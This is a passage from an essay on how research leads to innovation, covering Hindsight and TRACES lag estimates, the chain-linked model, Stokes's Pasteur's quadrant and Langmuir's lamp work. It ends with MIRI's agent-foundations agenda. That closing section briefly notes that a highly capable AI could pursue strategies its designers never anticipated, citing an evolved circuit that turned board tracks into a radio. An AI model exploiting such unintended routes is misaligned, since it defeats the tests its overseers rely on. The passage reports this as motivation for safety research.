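The two original studies also classified research differently. Hindsight counted research as directed if it addressed an identifiable problem, even a general one that affected many weapons. TRACES required a "specific application concept" before research counted as mission-oriented. For example, a mathematician might study how to separate signals from noise because radar engineers find this difficult. Hindsight would count this as directed research, but a TRACES team that read its definition strictly could call it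 non-mission, since the mathematician has no particular radar in mind. Each TRACES team also classified its own events, without common rules as detailed as Hindsight's.

This difference in labels could explain much of the gap between the two studies. If a TRACES team reclassified every science event in Hindsight as non-mission research, that category's share of events would rise from 0.3% to 9%. It might rise further if the team also reclassified some of the technology events, such as work on new materials. The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of technologies and from the many engineering advances that Hindsight counted.

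### What the sponsors wanted

Both sponsors had a stake in the answer. Congress had questioned the payoff from defence research, and Lyons and colleagues thought Hindsight looked like a justification of the department's way of doing research. One proposal Hindsight examined was that the military could cut its research budget and rely on work funded by NASA and the NSF. Hindsight found that the department had directly funded 85% of the events, which suited the department because it counted against that proposal.

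The NSF had the opposite interest, since its budget would have been harder to defend if undirected research contributed almost nothing. TRACES described research as "a fund of knowledge against which withdrawals can be made", much as Bush had in 1945. The NSF had also tried to influence how the Department of Defense presented Hindsight's results. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* in 1966 that an early Hindsight draft called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small". After the NSF and the White House science office expressed concern, the authors changed the passage to say that recent science had contributed most when it was oriented towards a need.

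This doesn't show that either group falsified its data, because a sponsor can influence the result without dishonesty by choosing which technologies to study and how far back to trace their origins.

In 1979 the economists Mowery and Rosenberg criticised a different part of the evidence. They reviewed several studies, including Hindsight, that seemed to show that demand drives innovation, and objected that these studies treated almost any need as a demand. People have countless unmet needs, so a need alone doesn't explain why one invention appeared when it did and another never appeared. Sherwin and Isenson had reported that a recognised defence need motivated nearly 95% of their events. But the teams were always likely to find a military purpose, because they started from finished weapons and traced the parts back through people who mostly worked for the military.

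Despite this objection, the radar and propeller cases still count against the linear model, because in both a practical problem prompted scientific research. But they don't show that a practical problem is enough to produce the science, or that scientists working without one would have contributed less.

### An invented example

A made-up case shows how labels and time windows affect a lag. Suppose a mine first uses a new gas sensor in 2000, and an analyst traces the sensor back to five pieces of research.

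| Year | Research | Label | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | A physicist explains how gases stick to crystals | Basic | 45 |
| 1976 | Chemists find that the gas changes a crystal's electrical resistance | Basic | 24 |
| 1988 | A university team, paid by a mining company, works out why moisture weakens the effect | Basic | 12 |
| 1992 | Engineers find a coating that keeps moisture out | Applied | 8 |
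| 1996 | Engineers find the crystal that responds best to methane | Applied | 4 |

The average lag is (45 + 24 + 12) / 3 = 27 years for basic research and (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 years for applied research.

The 1988 project is hard to classify because the university team wanted a general explanation, while the company wanted a sensor that worked in damp mines. A second analyst decides that the company's purpose matters more and labels the project applied. The average lag rises to (45 + 24) / 2 = 34.5 years for basic research and to (12 + 8 + 4) / 3 = 8 years for applied research. Both types of research now seem slower, although no date has changed and the average of all five lags is still 18.6 years.

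This happens whenever the relabelled project has a lag between the two averages. The 1988 project's 12-year lag was short for basic research and long for applied research, so moving it from basic to applied raises both averages. Analysts disagree most about borderline projects, which are also likely to have middling lags.

Now suppose that the analysts ignore anything more than 20 years old. The research of 1955 and 1976 disappears.

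| Rule | Basic events | Average basic lag | Applied events | Average applied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no time limit | 3 | 27 years | 2 | 6 years |
| 1988 relabelled, no time limit | 2 | 34.5 years | 3 | 8 years |
| Original labels, 20-year limit | 1 | 12 years | 2 | 6 years |
| 1988 relabelled, 20-year limit | 0 | None | 3 | 8 years |

With a 20-year limit, the average lag cannot exceed 20 years, however long the true lags were. The limit cuts the basic average from 27 years to 12 but does not change the applied average, because only basic research was old enough to be excluded. If the analyst also relabels the 1988 project, no basic research remains in the history of the sensor. A reader who saw only the last row might conclude that the mining company did not depend on basic research, even though its engineers could not have started without the discovery of 1976.

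### Borrowing a lag from either study

Hindsight's nine-year lag covers science that addressed a recognised military problem, ended up in an American weapon and was mostly done after 1935, so it is not a general figure for basic research. TRACES allows an estimate of 25 years for research that contributed to five successful inventions and that separate teams had judged to have no specific application in view. Some projects could have gone into either average.

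A funder who wanted to apply these lags to another field, such as AI alignment, would have to guess how each study's teams would have labelled a proposal. For a proposal like the mathematician's work on radar signals, the lag could be nine years under one study's rules and 25 under the other's.

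## The chain-linked model of 1986 and the defence of the linear model

Project Hindsight's radar engineers and torpedo designers ran into practical problems that led to new science. In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), the Stanford mechanical engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg proposed a model in which this is a normal part of innovation.

Kline and Rosenberg compared the linear model to a one-way street. They wrote that most serious students of innovation already recognised its faults, but that people kept using it, especially in politics, because nobody gives up a way of thinking about a complex situation until they have a better one. In their replacement, the chain-linked model, innovation starts from a market need and a design, and draws on research when existing knowledge is not enough. They applied the model only to commercial innovation, because they thought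 military innovation differed in some ways.

### How the chain-linked model works

The model has five paths. The main one, the central chain of innovation, runs from a potential market to an initial design, detailed design and testing, redesign and production, and distribution and sale. The initial design may be an invention, but Kline and Rosenberg thought it was more often an "analytic design", in which engineers work out a new arrangement of existing components or adapt an existing design to a new task.

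Kline and Rosenberg's diagram starts the chain with a potential market, but their text starts it with a design. They probably didn't think this mattered much, since they regarded the dispute over whether markets pull innovation or technology pushes it as artificial. Each market need leads to a new design, and each successful design changes the market.

Unlike the linear model, the chain-linked model includes feedback from later stages of the chain to earlier ones. Engineers redesign a part that breaks in testing, and a company changes the next version of a product after customers complain. Boeing's 707 airliner outsold Douglas's DC-8 partly because it reached the market first, but Kline and Rosenberg thought it might have mattered more that Boeing quickly corrected its early misjudgements about the aircraft's size and range.

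Science lies alongside the chain, and people draw on it at any stage. In Kline and Rosenberg's example, an engineer wants a carburettor that mixes fuel and air much more thoroughly, so that a car uses less fuel. The engineer first tries to think of an existing device that would do the job, then asks colleagues, searches the literature and consults experts. The engineer should start new research, which is slower and much more expensive, only if all of this fails. Most innovators use what people in their organisation already know.

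The research they need depends on where they get stuck. During the first design, it may be long-range science that looks just like academic research. In development, it is more often a study of how the components behave together, such as whether a new aircraft is stable. In production, it is usually a search for cheaper ways to make the parts.

A rarer path leads directly from new science to a new kind of product. Kline and Rosenberg's examples are semiconductors, lasers, atom bombs and genetic engineering. They thought such cases could create whole industries, so they kept something close to the linear model as one path among five.

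The remaining path leads from products back to science. Pasteur could not have done his work without the microscope, or Galileo without the telescope. Kline and Rosenberg considered it an open question whether science had so far depended on technology more than innovation had depended on science.

Micaëlli, Forest and colleagues (2014), in *How to improve Kline and Rosenberg's chain-linked model of innovation*, accept the general approach but think the model leaves too much out. It omits the outside environment, such as laws or schools, and puts all knowledge into a single box. It is also unclear whether the model can describe how innovation changes over the long run. They see its ability to fit many different stories of innovation as a strength. This is also a weakness, because a model with arrows in nearly every direction is hard to prove wrong, whereas a counterexample can refute the linear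 model.

### The evidence that research seldom comes first

Kline and Rosenberg cite Marquis's tabulation of more than a thousand successful innovations. Almost three quarters reportedly began from a perceived market need, and about a quarter from a perceived technical opportunity.

Rosenberg's own earlier criticism of Hindsight, that almost any need can be counted as a demand, applies to these figures too. The tabulation also records what prompted people to start, which can be very different from the knowledge they used. A company might start work on a smaller radio because customers want one, but need recent physics to build it. A technical opportunity also doesn't have to come from research. The figures therefore give little idea of how often research came first.

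Kline and Rosenberg's bicycle example is a better argument. They wrote that nobody had an acceptable analysis of how a bicycle with a rider stays upright, and that an engineer expert in dynamics had recently tried to produce one and failed. Yet people had invented the bicycle a century earlier and had improved it many times since. This one example is enough to refute Bush's statement that the new knowledge needed for jobs and health can come "only" from basic research, at least if he meant it literally.

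Small improvements that need little new science can also add up. Power stations burned seven pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine tenths of a pound in the 1960s. The gain came from many little-known changes to boilers, turbines and steels.

Sometimes practical work produced the science. Thomas Edison often expressed contempt for mathematicians, but he had to pay one to analyse the parallel circuit for his electric lighting system. Ludwig Prandtl had to invent a method of analysis to work on problems of air flow over wings, and that method grew into asymptotic perturbation theory, a branch of mathematics.

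### Engineering knowledge that is not science

Kline and Rosenberg also rejected the common view that technology is merely applied science. As evidence, they cited three cases from Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology. Vincenti later included these cases in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990).

One case is the propeller tests that W. F. Durand and E. P. Lesley ran between 1916 and 1926. An aircraft designer needs to know how well a propeller of a given shape will perform, even if nobody can explain why. Another case is flush riveting, which American manufacturers developed between about 1930 and 1950 to fasten an aircraft's metal skin with rivets that lie level with the surface. Much of what they learned was how to do this in a factory, and Vincenti called it "technological knowledge without science".

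His third case, control-volume analysis, is more theoretical. An engineer draws an imaginary boundary around a device, such as a jet engine, and accounts for everything that crosses it. The engineer can then calculate the engine's thrust without fully describing what happens inside. The method uses the laws of physics, but Vincenti thought it showed a difference between how engineers and physicists think.

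The structural engineer Schmidt (2008) quotes his conclusion that technology is "an autonomous body of knowledge". He also wrote that technology interacts with science, so by "autonomous" he did not mean isolated.

These cases are strong evidence against the view that technology is applied science, but weaker evidence against a linear model whose first stages can be any kind of research. Durand and Lesley were looking for new knowledge for a practical purpose, so the OECD would probably classify their tests as applied research. Someone could accept all of Vincenti's findings and still believe that research comes before development, as long as they did not require the research to be a study of nature.

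### What a lag means when influence runs both ways

Engineers built steam engines long before anyone worked out thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. In *Technology and basic science*, Oliveira calls this the prime example of a technology that succeeded without a science and then gave rise to one. Engineers later used thermodynamics to guide their work. A 2015 post on the blog Nintil quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who wrote that Charles Parsons built the first steam turbine because he knew from thermodynamics that it was possible.

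Thomas Newcomen's steam engine dates from 1712, Sadi Carnot's founding work on thermodynamics from 1824 and Parsons's turbine from 1884. An analyst who pairs Carnot's work with the first of these engines gets

L = 1712 − 1824 = −112 years

and one who pairs it with the turbine gets

L = 1884 − 1824 = 60 years

The negative figure measures how long people used steam engines before they understood them, while the positive figure is an ordinary lag. Their average, −26 years, has no useful meaning, so an analyst has to establish which way the influence ran before averaging the lags. The same post cites Anton Howes's point that early steam engines, such as Newcomen's, benefited from scientists' understanding of vacuums. The history therefore runs from science to technology, back to science and then to technology again, and the lag depends on which part the analyst picks.

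The chain-linked model also changes the meaning of a short positive lag. Suppose a company starts designing a pump in 2000 and finds in 2004 that the seals fail. It commissions research, gets an answer in 2005 and sells the pump in 2006. The lag from result to use is only one year, because the company already had a design, a factory and customers when the answer came.

Suppose instead that a university had published the same result in 1985, as part of a general study of friction. The company's engineers would have found it in the literature in 2004 and could have sold the pump in 2005. The lag would have been 20 years, but the pump would have reached customers a year sooner. A funder who preferred research with short lags would choose the commissioned project, even though the company would have been better off with the university's result.

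Sometimes the delay has little to do with research. Scientists had largely completed the basic research for synthetic rubber before the First World War, but natural rubber was cheap between the wars, so companies had little reason to make a substitute. Synthetic rubber became important only when the Second World War cut off much of the natural supply. The lag of more than 20 years mostly reflects the price of natural rubber.

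The date of first use can be just as misleading, because a lag measured to that date leaves out the time an invention takes to become worth having. Kline and Rosenberg thought it a serious mistake to treat an innovation as entering the economy at a precise time. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 was a novelty with no economic value. John Enos studied four major new processes in oil refining and found that their introduction reduced costs by an average of 1.5% a year, while later improvements to them reduced costs by considerably more.

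Kline and Rosenberg's account suggests that the delay may depend more on the maturity of the science than on whether the research is basic or applied. A skilled engineer can use a predictive science, such as mechanics, immediately. Where the science cannot yet predict what will work, as with combustion, new alloys and most new drugs in 1986, developers have to build something, test it and redesign it, often many times. They may solve one problem only to find another behind it, which Kline and Rosenberg compared to a climber reaching a false summit. They did not measure these delays, but if they were right, delays in a new field with little predictive theory should be long and very uncertain.

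### The defence by Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo

Oliveira quotes Rosenberg, who wrote in 1991 that everybody knew the linear model was dead. Oliveira also quotes Christopher Freeman, a founder of innovation studies, who was less sure. In 1996 Freeman remarked on how often people had demolished the model, and suggested that parts of it might still be useful for the innovations needed to deal with environmental damage.

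Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo made a fuller case in *In defence of the linear model* (2010). They had grown tired of papers that opened by declaring the model wrong. They accepted some of the criticisms, but thought that many others relied on loose interpretations and unwarranted assumptions, and attacked a caricature. They also argued that a refined version of the model could easily accommodate many of the criticisms.

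Kline and Rosenberg's argument about stored knowledge seems to be a criticism of this kind. They called it "ludicrous" to think that anyone could make an important innovation using only the science of the last two years. It probably is, but Bush had not claimed that anyone could. His fund of capital is much like a store of knowledge, and all the knowledge in it was once new. As Oliveira points out, the argument applies to the research under way at any given moment, not to basic science as a whole. It supports the view that research can take a long time to lead to innovations, which defenders of the linear model can accept.

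A refined model can also include feedback between design, production and sales. Its central claim would be that advances in science make new technologies possible, often after a long delay and many setbacks. It would not imply that every innovation starts in a laboratory or that every discovery leads to a product.

This modest claim is most plausible in industries that depend heavily on science. Orsenigo worked for much of his career on one of them, studying how biotechnology changed the pharmaceutical industry, including the new importance of university research and the companies that grew out of it (Malerba, Cantner and Breschi, 2021, *Introduction to the special issue in honor of Luigi Orsenigo*). *Embracing complexity*, an article on bioethics, names monoclonal antibodies as an obvious case of therapies that came out of basic science, although it calls the idea that healthcare innovation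 always starts that way implausible. Kline and Rosenberg's own exceptions include genetic engineering, so the two sides disagree less about these industries than their titles and tone suggest.

They disagree more about how much the exceptions matter. Han and Magee (2017), in *Testing the science/technology relationship by analysis of patent citations of scientific papers*, studied 605,212 American patents in 44 fields of technology. They knew of only one clear case in which new science led more or less directly to new technology, a sensor for reading magnetic disks that grew out of a Nobel-winning discovery, though they thought there might be a handful of others. They hadn't checked every patent for such cases, but their remark fits Kline and Rosenberg's view that the direct path is rare.

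Another of their findings fits the linear model better. They compared new clusters of patents with newly emerging topics in science and found that the patents could come first but usually didn't, though the links between the two were weak. Han and Magee read Balconi and colleagues as holding that science both leads technology and follows it, which is far from a one-way path from science to technology.

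Kline and Rosenberg were probably right that most innovations do not begin with research, but the few that do may still be important. A funder cannot judge their share of the total benefit by counting innovations, because a new colour of car paint and the laser each count as one. Hindsight's count of events had the same problem.

Balconi and colleagues also argued that the linear model is neutral about policy and leads to a recommendation only when combined with other assumptions. Disagreement among the model's opponents gives this some support. According to Nintil, the writer Matt Ridley and the economist Mariana Mazzucato both reject the model, but Ridley concludes that governments should not spend heavily on basic science, while Mazzucato sees more areas for them to invest in. Oliveira thinks the model was far from neutral in practice. He agrees with Edgerton that nobody held it, and argues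 that critics invented it to attack Bush's case for public funding. Both views can be right, because people can use or attack a model in support of one policy even if it is compatible with many.

The linear model also appeals to people who have to plan. *Beyond Bench and Bedside*, an article on how medical research reaches patients, notes that the model puts the stages of innovation on a timescale and suggests a clear division of labour. Anyone who wants to calculate the lag between research and first use needs that timescale. Feedback after the research is finished does little to disrupt the calculation, because the analyst can still date both events.

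Influence from practice to research is harder to fit into the linear model. A defender could treat Prandtl's research on wings as the first stage of a new sequence, but this leaves out why he did the research, which a funder deciding what to support would want to know. The defender would also have to choose a label for work that Prandtl did to solve a practical problem and that gave mathematicians a new field.

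## Stokes and use-inspired basic research, 1997

Donald Stokes thought that work like Prandtl's research on wings should be called both basic and applied. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he disputed the common view that the goals of understanding and usefulness conflict. His model case was Louis Pasteur, whose kind of work he called use-inspired basic research, meaning research that seeks fundamental understanding and also responds to a practical need.

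### Folding the line

In *Completing the Bush Model*, a talk for the fiftieth anniversary of Bush's report, Stokes asked where Pasteur belongs on the line people often imagine running from basic to applied research. Pasteur belongs at both ends, because he wanted to understand disease at the most fundamental level and also to deal with anthrax in sheep, cholera in chickens, rabies in people, and the spoilage of milk, wine and vinegar.

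Stokes thought it was clearly a mistake to place Pasteur in the middle of the line from basic to applied research. The middle would suit someone with a moderate interest in both understanding and use. Pasteur had a strong interest in both, so he would occupy two points on a line where each researcher should have one.

Stokes solved this by folding the line at its midpoint so that the basic half points straight up. The vertical axis then shows how strongly the search for understanding motivates the research, and the horizontal axis shows how strongly practical use motivates it. Pasteur can now be placed at a single point that is high on both axes.

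On the line, a project that is basic to degree x is applied to degree 1 − x, so the two degrees cannot both be close to 1. On the plane, the two degrees are independent, so both can be close to 1 or both close to 0.

Stokes treated each motive as either present or absent, which gave him four cells. He saw no need to divide them this way, but did so because people like dichotomies.

| | Use is not a motive | Use is a motive |
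|---|---|---|
| Understanding is a motive | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| Understanding is not a motive | No name | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Stokes classified Niels Bohr's search for a model of the atom as research with no immediate use in mind, even though Bohr's ideas went on to remake the world. A project's cell in Stokes's table therefore depends on the researcher's aims rather than the results.

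Edison wanted to sell electric lighting, and Stokes says he never gave his staff five minutes to think about the deeper significance of what they found. When Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, he noticed what is now called the Edison effect, wrote it down and carried on. Stokes cites Rosenberg's observation that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had thought about what the effect meant. Stokes probably exaggerates Edison's lack of interest in theory, since Edison did pay for mathematical help, though he wanted it for his lighting system.

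The fourth cell is for research that seeks neither a general explanation nor an application. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, by the psychologist Klahr (2019), quotes Stokes's example, the systematic research on the markings and incidence of species that went into Peterson's guide to North American birds. Bird watchers find the guide useful, so the example fits only if the researchers did not have them in mind. Stokes insisted that this cell is not empty because it shows that his scheme does more than redraw the old line between basic and applied research. The line has no place for such work, since research that is not at all basic has to be entirely applied.

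Stokes's use-inspired basic research is a broader category than the OECD's oriented basic research, because it includes research done with a particular application in mind, as Pasteur's often was.

### Why Pasteur studied fermentation

Pasteur began as a chemist who studied crystals. In 1848 he announced that racemic acid is a mixture of two mirror-image forms of tartaric acid, which rotate polarised light in opposite directions. Stokes counted this early work as pure discovery. Pasteur came to believe that only living things produce such asymmetric substances.

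In 1854 Pasteur became dean of a new science faculty in Lille, an industrial city, and the education minister stressed the faculty's importance to local industry. *Louis Pasteur, from physical chemistry to biology* (Hervé This, 2022) reports that in the autumn of 1856 a manufacturer named Bigo, the father of one of the students, asked Pasteur for help. Bigo made alcohol from beet juice, but the alcohol was acidic and the vats smelled foul. That December, Pasteur's wife wrote that he was spending his days in an alcohol factory. He identified lactic acid as one of the things spoiling the alcohol and went on to study the fermentation that produces it.

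In 1857 Pasteur attributed his interest in fermentation to a scientific question rather than to the trouble in Bigo's vats. He had been studying amyl alcohol, a by-product of fermentation, and had found that it was a mixture of two forms, only one of which rotated light. Other chemists assumed that this form got the property from sugar. Pasteur thought its structure was too unlike sugar's for that, and he wanted to find out whether the ferment was responsible. By this account he was following up his idea about asymmetry and life, and might have studied fermentation even if nothing had gone wrong in Bigo's vats.

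In 1880 Pasteur told the story again but left out the amyl alcohol. He said he had turned to fermentation after seeing microorganisms consume one form of tartaric acid in preference to the other. This cannot be the whole explanation, because *The discovery of biological enantioselectivity* (Gal, 2008) dates that observation to 1857, and Pasteur had begun his fermentation studies in late 1856.

Gal thinks the evidence strongly suggests that Lille and Bigo's appeal played a significant role. Hervé This sees no need to choose between the industrial and the scientific explanation, and the Institut Pasteur includes both in its history. These accounts support Stokes's view that Pasteur had two motives, but they also show that establishing a motive takes a lot of evidence. Someone might put the work in Bohr's cell after reading only the 1857 paper, or in Edison's after reading only Pasteur's wife's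 letter. Funders usually have much less evidence about a researcher's motives than historians have about Pasteur's.

### Langmuir and General Electric's lamps

The chemist Irving Langmuir joined General Electric's research laboratory in 1909. The company was developing lamps with tungsten filaments in a vacuum, and the bulbs gradually turned black. Most people blamed traces of gas and wanted a better vacuum. Langmuir found that the blackening came from tungsten evaporating from the filament, and that of the remaining gases, only water vapour mattered much.

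Langmuir therefore tried adding gas. According to *The Man Who Found The Universe In A Light Bulb* in Invention & Technology, many of the evaporating atoms hit gas molecules and went back to the filament. But the gas also carried heat away, which wasted electricity. Thick filaments were less affected than thin ones, but most lamps needed thin ones. Langmuir solved the problem by winding thin wire into a tight coil, which behaved like a thicker filament.

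His work on surfaces also began with lamps. Manufacturers added thorium oxide to filaments to improve their mechanical behaviour when hot, and some of these filaments gave off unusually many electrons. According to *Irving Langmuir*, Suits and Martin's 1974 memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, he traced the effect to a one-atom-thick layer of thorium on the surface.

At the time, scientists thought that gas clinging to a solid formed a fairly thick sheath. Langmuir proposed instead that it forms a single layer, in which each molecule stays for a while and then evaporates. Suppose that molecules already cover a fraction θ of the surface, and that the gas has pressure p. New molecules settle on the bare part at a rate proportional to p(1 − θ), and molecules leave the covered part at a rate proportional to θ. When the two rates are equal,

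θ = Kp / (1 + Kp)

where K depends on the temperature and the materials. At low pressure, doubling the pressure nearly doubles the coverage, while at high pressure the surface is almost full and extra pressure makes little difference. Nothing in the equation is specific to lamps. According to the Nobel Prize's *Irving Langmuir*, an official biography, he arrived at his general theory after further experiments with films of oil on water. He won the chemistry prize in 1932.

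Stokes stressed that scientists had never seen such surfaces until companies manufactured them, so the thing that needed explaining came from technology. He also said that Langmuir's surface physics laid the basis for patents that protected General Electric's market position for years. That account merges several pieces of work. The gas-filled lamp came mainly from Langmuir's studies of evaporation and heat loss, not his theory of surface films. The thorium filaments fit Stokes's description better. They gave off up to fifty times as many electrons as pure tungsten, and General Electric soon used them in its vacuum tubes.

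It is less clear that practical use inspired Langmuir himself. He wrote that he did not "have any applications in mind" in his early experiments with hot filaments. In *Research And Dr. Langmuir*, Hawkins, the laboratory's executive engineer for over thirty years, recalled that Langmuir wasn't looking for a better lamp and wanted to know why the bulbs darkened. Science News' *Nobel Prize in Chemistry Is Awarded Dr. Langmuir* (1932) called his inventions by-products of "pure science" experiments. Going by these accounts, he belongs in Bohr's quadrant.

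But Langmuir did sometimes care about use. Suits and Martin write that he added gases to lamps to see how they would affect the lamps' life. Later, his colleague Ernst Alexanderson asked him why the radio tubes of the day could not handle high power, and Langmuir's answer led to tubes that could.

His employer's motives are easier to establish. General Electric set up the laboratory because Westinghouse was buying the rights to better lamps that German scientists had invented. Elihu Thomson, one of the company's founders, wanted it for commercial applications of new principles, "and even for the discovery of those principles". Willis Whitney, the director, let Langmuir study whatever interested him, but every subject studied there had some connection with the company's business.

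### Two trajectories in place of a pipeline

The four cells sort research by motive but don't show how one piece of research leads to another. To show this, Stokes proposed replacing the linear model with two "loosely coupled trajectories", one for scientific understanding and one for technological know-how. Much of the time the two advance independently, with scientists learning things without much help from technology and engineers improving machines by design and tinkering without any new science. At other times either one strongly influences the other, often through use-inspired basic research.

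Stokes expected the links between science and technology to multiply. People already recognized that technology increasingly depends on science, but he thought they had been slower to notice that science increasingly depends on technology, and for more than instruments. His example was physicists trying to build semiconductors one layer of atoms at a time. They needed a fundamental advance in science, but they would not have discovered the phenomena they were studying if engineers had not made electronic components so small.

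Klahr thinks this part of Stokes's argument matters more than the famous quadrants, and complains that hardly anyone cites its diagram. His own examples are research in solid-state physics, which eventually led to the mobile phone, and problems with Edison's power networks, which eventually led to abstract mathematical theories of networks.

The two trajectories are much like Kline and Rosenberg's chain-linked model, but they describe how whole bodies of knowledge grow over decades, not how a company develops a product. They are just as hard to refute, because almost any history fits two trajectories that only sometimes influence each other.

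If scientific understanding and technology advance on only loosely coupled trajectories, as Stokes proposed, a discovery that nobody has used yet may never find a use, and waiting longer will not necessarily produce one. In the linear model, the same delay is only a research lag, because the discovery is still on its way to being used.

### Whose motive, and when

Stokes assigns research to cells by motive, but people working on the same project can have different motives. Langmuir's early work belongs in Bohr's cell if classified by his own stated motive, and in Pasteur's if classified by the laboratory's.

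*The False Dichotomy*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, deals with this by separating the government's reasons for funding research from the conditions under which people do it. A health agency can fund biology because it wants to cure diseases and still leave biologists as free as any university scientist. The article calls this Jeffersonian research, a term it takes from Gerald Holton and Gerhard Sonnert. It proposes that agencies define basic research by the creative conditions in which people do it. A funder could then observe, at least roughly, whether a project is basic without guessing what the researcher is thinking.

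The same article describes what happened when a funder did ask researchers about usefulness. In 1970, through the Mansfield Amendment, Congress barred the US military from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The military's research agencies then made academics explain in their proposals how each project would help. Most of them had no way of knowing, so they speculated. The proposals now included a practical motive, but many researchers had probably supplied one only because it was required.

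Researchers can also profess a motive because it is fashionable. Klahr cites Janet Kolodner's claim that the learning sciences, the study of how people learn, take place entirely in Pasteur's quadrant. If so, all proposals in that field belong in the same quadrant, and a funder cannot use the quadrants to choose between them.

Motives also change over time. The Roots of Progress' *Pasteur's quadrant*, a blog post broadly sympathetic to Stokes, argues that at any given moment a project aims at either discovery or invention, and that people like Pasteur are distinctive because they switch quickly between the two. The inventors of the transistor wanted a device, had to do new physics several times to get it, and returned to engineering each time. At DuPont the research came first, and nylon came unexpectedly out of work on polymer chemistry.

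If this is right, whether a project belongs in Pasteur's quadrant depends partly on the period one looks at, because a project that switches aims every few months has one aim in any given week but two over a year. The claim is probably too strong, though. When Langmuir asked why a bulb turned black, the answer would be useful to General Electric whether or not he cared about that, and a researcher who did care could have pursued the question without switching aims.

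The post also shows how easily people disagree about a researcher's motive. It describes Pasteur's study of livestock diseases as purely scientific until a botched experiment gave him the clue to a vaccine. Stokes listed anthrax and chicken cholera among the practical problems that Pasteur wanted to solve, and said that every study the mature Pasteur did was applied. Both writers admire Pasteur and use him to make much the same point, but they put the same research in different cells.

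Even a sincere practical motive does not guarantee a practical result. Langmuir and his colleagues found that a tungsten filament coated with oxygen and caesium gives off electrons more efficiently than anything else then known. They had high hopes of using it in radio tubes, but another kind of filament became standard. Langmuir also hoped to use caesium ions to improve high-power tubes, but the improvement was modest. Bohr's work, which he did with no use in mind, contributed far more to technology than either project.

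### The evidence that use-inspired research works better

Many people have read Stokes as recommending Pasteur's quadrant over the others. Klahr found papers that added arrows to the diagram, all leading to Pasteur's quadrant, and one that called it Stokes's "most productive" quadrant. Another paper argued that academics who work outside it should probably not be in a professional school.

Klahr replies that Stokes drew no such arrows and did not rank the cells. The record mostly supports Klahr. Stokes called Bohr's work world-changing, and his two trajectories need pure science and pure engineering as well as the link between them. But in his talk, Stokes did want science policy to "accent the importance" of work in Pasteur's quadrant, and to combine judgements of what society needs with judgements of what is scientifically promising. He thought people had neglected this kind of research,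 but that does not mean he thought it was the best kind.

Klahr has trouble keeping to Stokes's definitions. He says studies of whether teaching methods work belong in the unnamed cell, partly because many have no immediate practical implications. But people presumably do such studies to improve teaching, and in Stokes's scheme that is a practical motive whatever the results.

Narayanamurti, Odumosu and Vinsel made a more radical criticism in *The Discovery-Invention Cycle* (2013). They objected most to Stokes keeping the words "basic" and "applied". They also thought that a researcher's motive at the time of the work is too narrow a basis for judging it, because what other people later do with the results can matter more. They proposed talking about discovery, which produces new knowledge about the world, and invention, which produces a new tool, device or process for a specific purpose.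 Either can lead to further discoveries or inventions.

They illustrated this with six Nobel Prizes in physics connected with information technology. The inventors of the transistor needed it to demonstrate a discovery, the transistor effect. Later transistors confined current to a very thin layer, and while studying such layers, Klaus von Klitzing discovered that a voltage he was measuring changed in exact steps. Zhores Alferov and Herbert Kroemer invented structures that combined different semiconductors and made lasers practical at room temperature. Other physicists then used similar structures to discover particles that seemed to carry a third of an electron's charge, and that research helped produce fast transistors for mobile phones.

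These cases are good evidence that discovery and invention influence each other. But Narayanamurti and colleagues, like the Hindsight teams, looked only at work that had succeeded, so the cases provide little evidence that moving between the two makes research more productive. A fair test would classify projects before anyone knew how they turned out, give each group similar resources, and count the failures.

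*RIP*, a shorter version of the paper in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recommends studying research over about fifty years. This is sensible for a historian but difficult for a funder, who has to choose between proposals this year. Discovery and invention are easier to check than motives, but only once a project has produced something. Buck (2022), in *Should We Abandon the Distinction Between Basic and Applied Research?*, nevertheless thinks that the model of discovery and invention, which Narayanamurti and Odumosu developed in a later book, could be extraordinarily useful to new funding agencies. It might help them organise research, for example by letting the same team move between science and engineering, even if it doesn't help them predict results.

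### No lag for any cell

Stokes classified research into four cells but gave no figure for how long research in any of them takes to reach use, so a funder who places a proposal in Pasteur's quadrant still has no estimate of its lag.

The lags within one cell can also differ greatly. In October 1912 Langmuir was still arguing about how electrons leave a hot filament. He then worked out that electrons already in the space around the filament repel the ones that follow. In 1913 his colleague William Coolidge used Langmuir's findings in a much better X-ray tube and showed it to leading radiologists. The lag was at most a little over a year.

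Langmuir's group also discovered that caesium atoms lose an electron when they hit a hot tungsten surface. Scientists soon used this effect to detect beams of molecules. In 1965, nearly thirty years after Langmuir published most of his work on hot filaments, engineers were still investigating it as a way to propel spacecraft. Both discoveries came from Langmuir's laboratory, and anyone who puts one in Pasteur's quadrant would probably put the other there too.

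Stokes's scheme doesn't specify when a lag begins, either. An analyst measuring how long Pasteur's research on fermentation took to become useful could start from his work on mirror-image crystals in 1848 or from Bigo's request in 1856. Whether to include the extra eight years depends on which of Pasteur's explanations the analyst believes.

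## Agent foundations: theory written before the systems it is meant for

Researchers in agent foundations, who study idealised agents, want to make AI systems safe even when those systems are far more capable than people. Unlike Pasteur, who could visit Bigo's factory and take samples from the vats, they have had no such system to examine. Nobody had built one when they wrote their best-known papers in the mid-2010s.

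Those papers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In 2013 it began to concentrate on agent foundations.

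### The case for theory first

The main statement of the approach is a technical agenda by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that a system more intelligent than people could find strategies its programmers had not imagined, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. They cited an evolutionary algorithm whose task was to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its design used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the parts that seemed relevant would not have produced this design.

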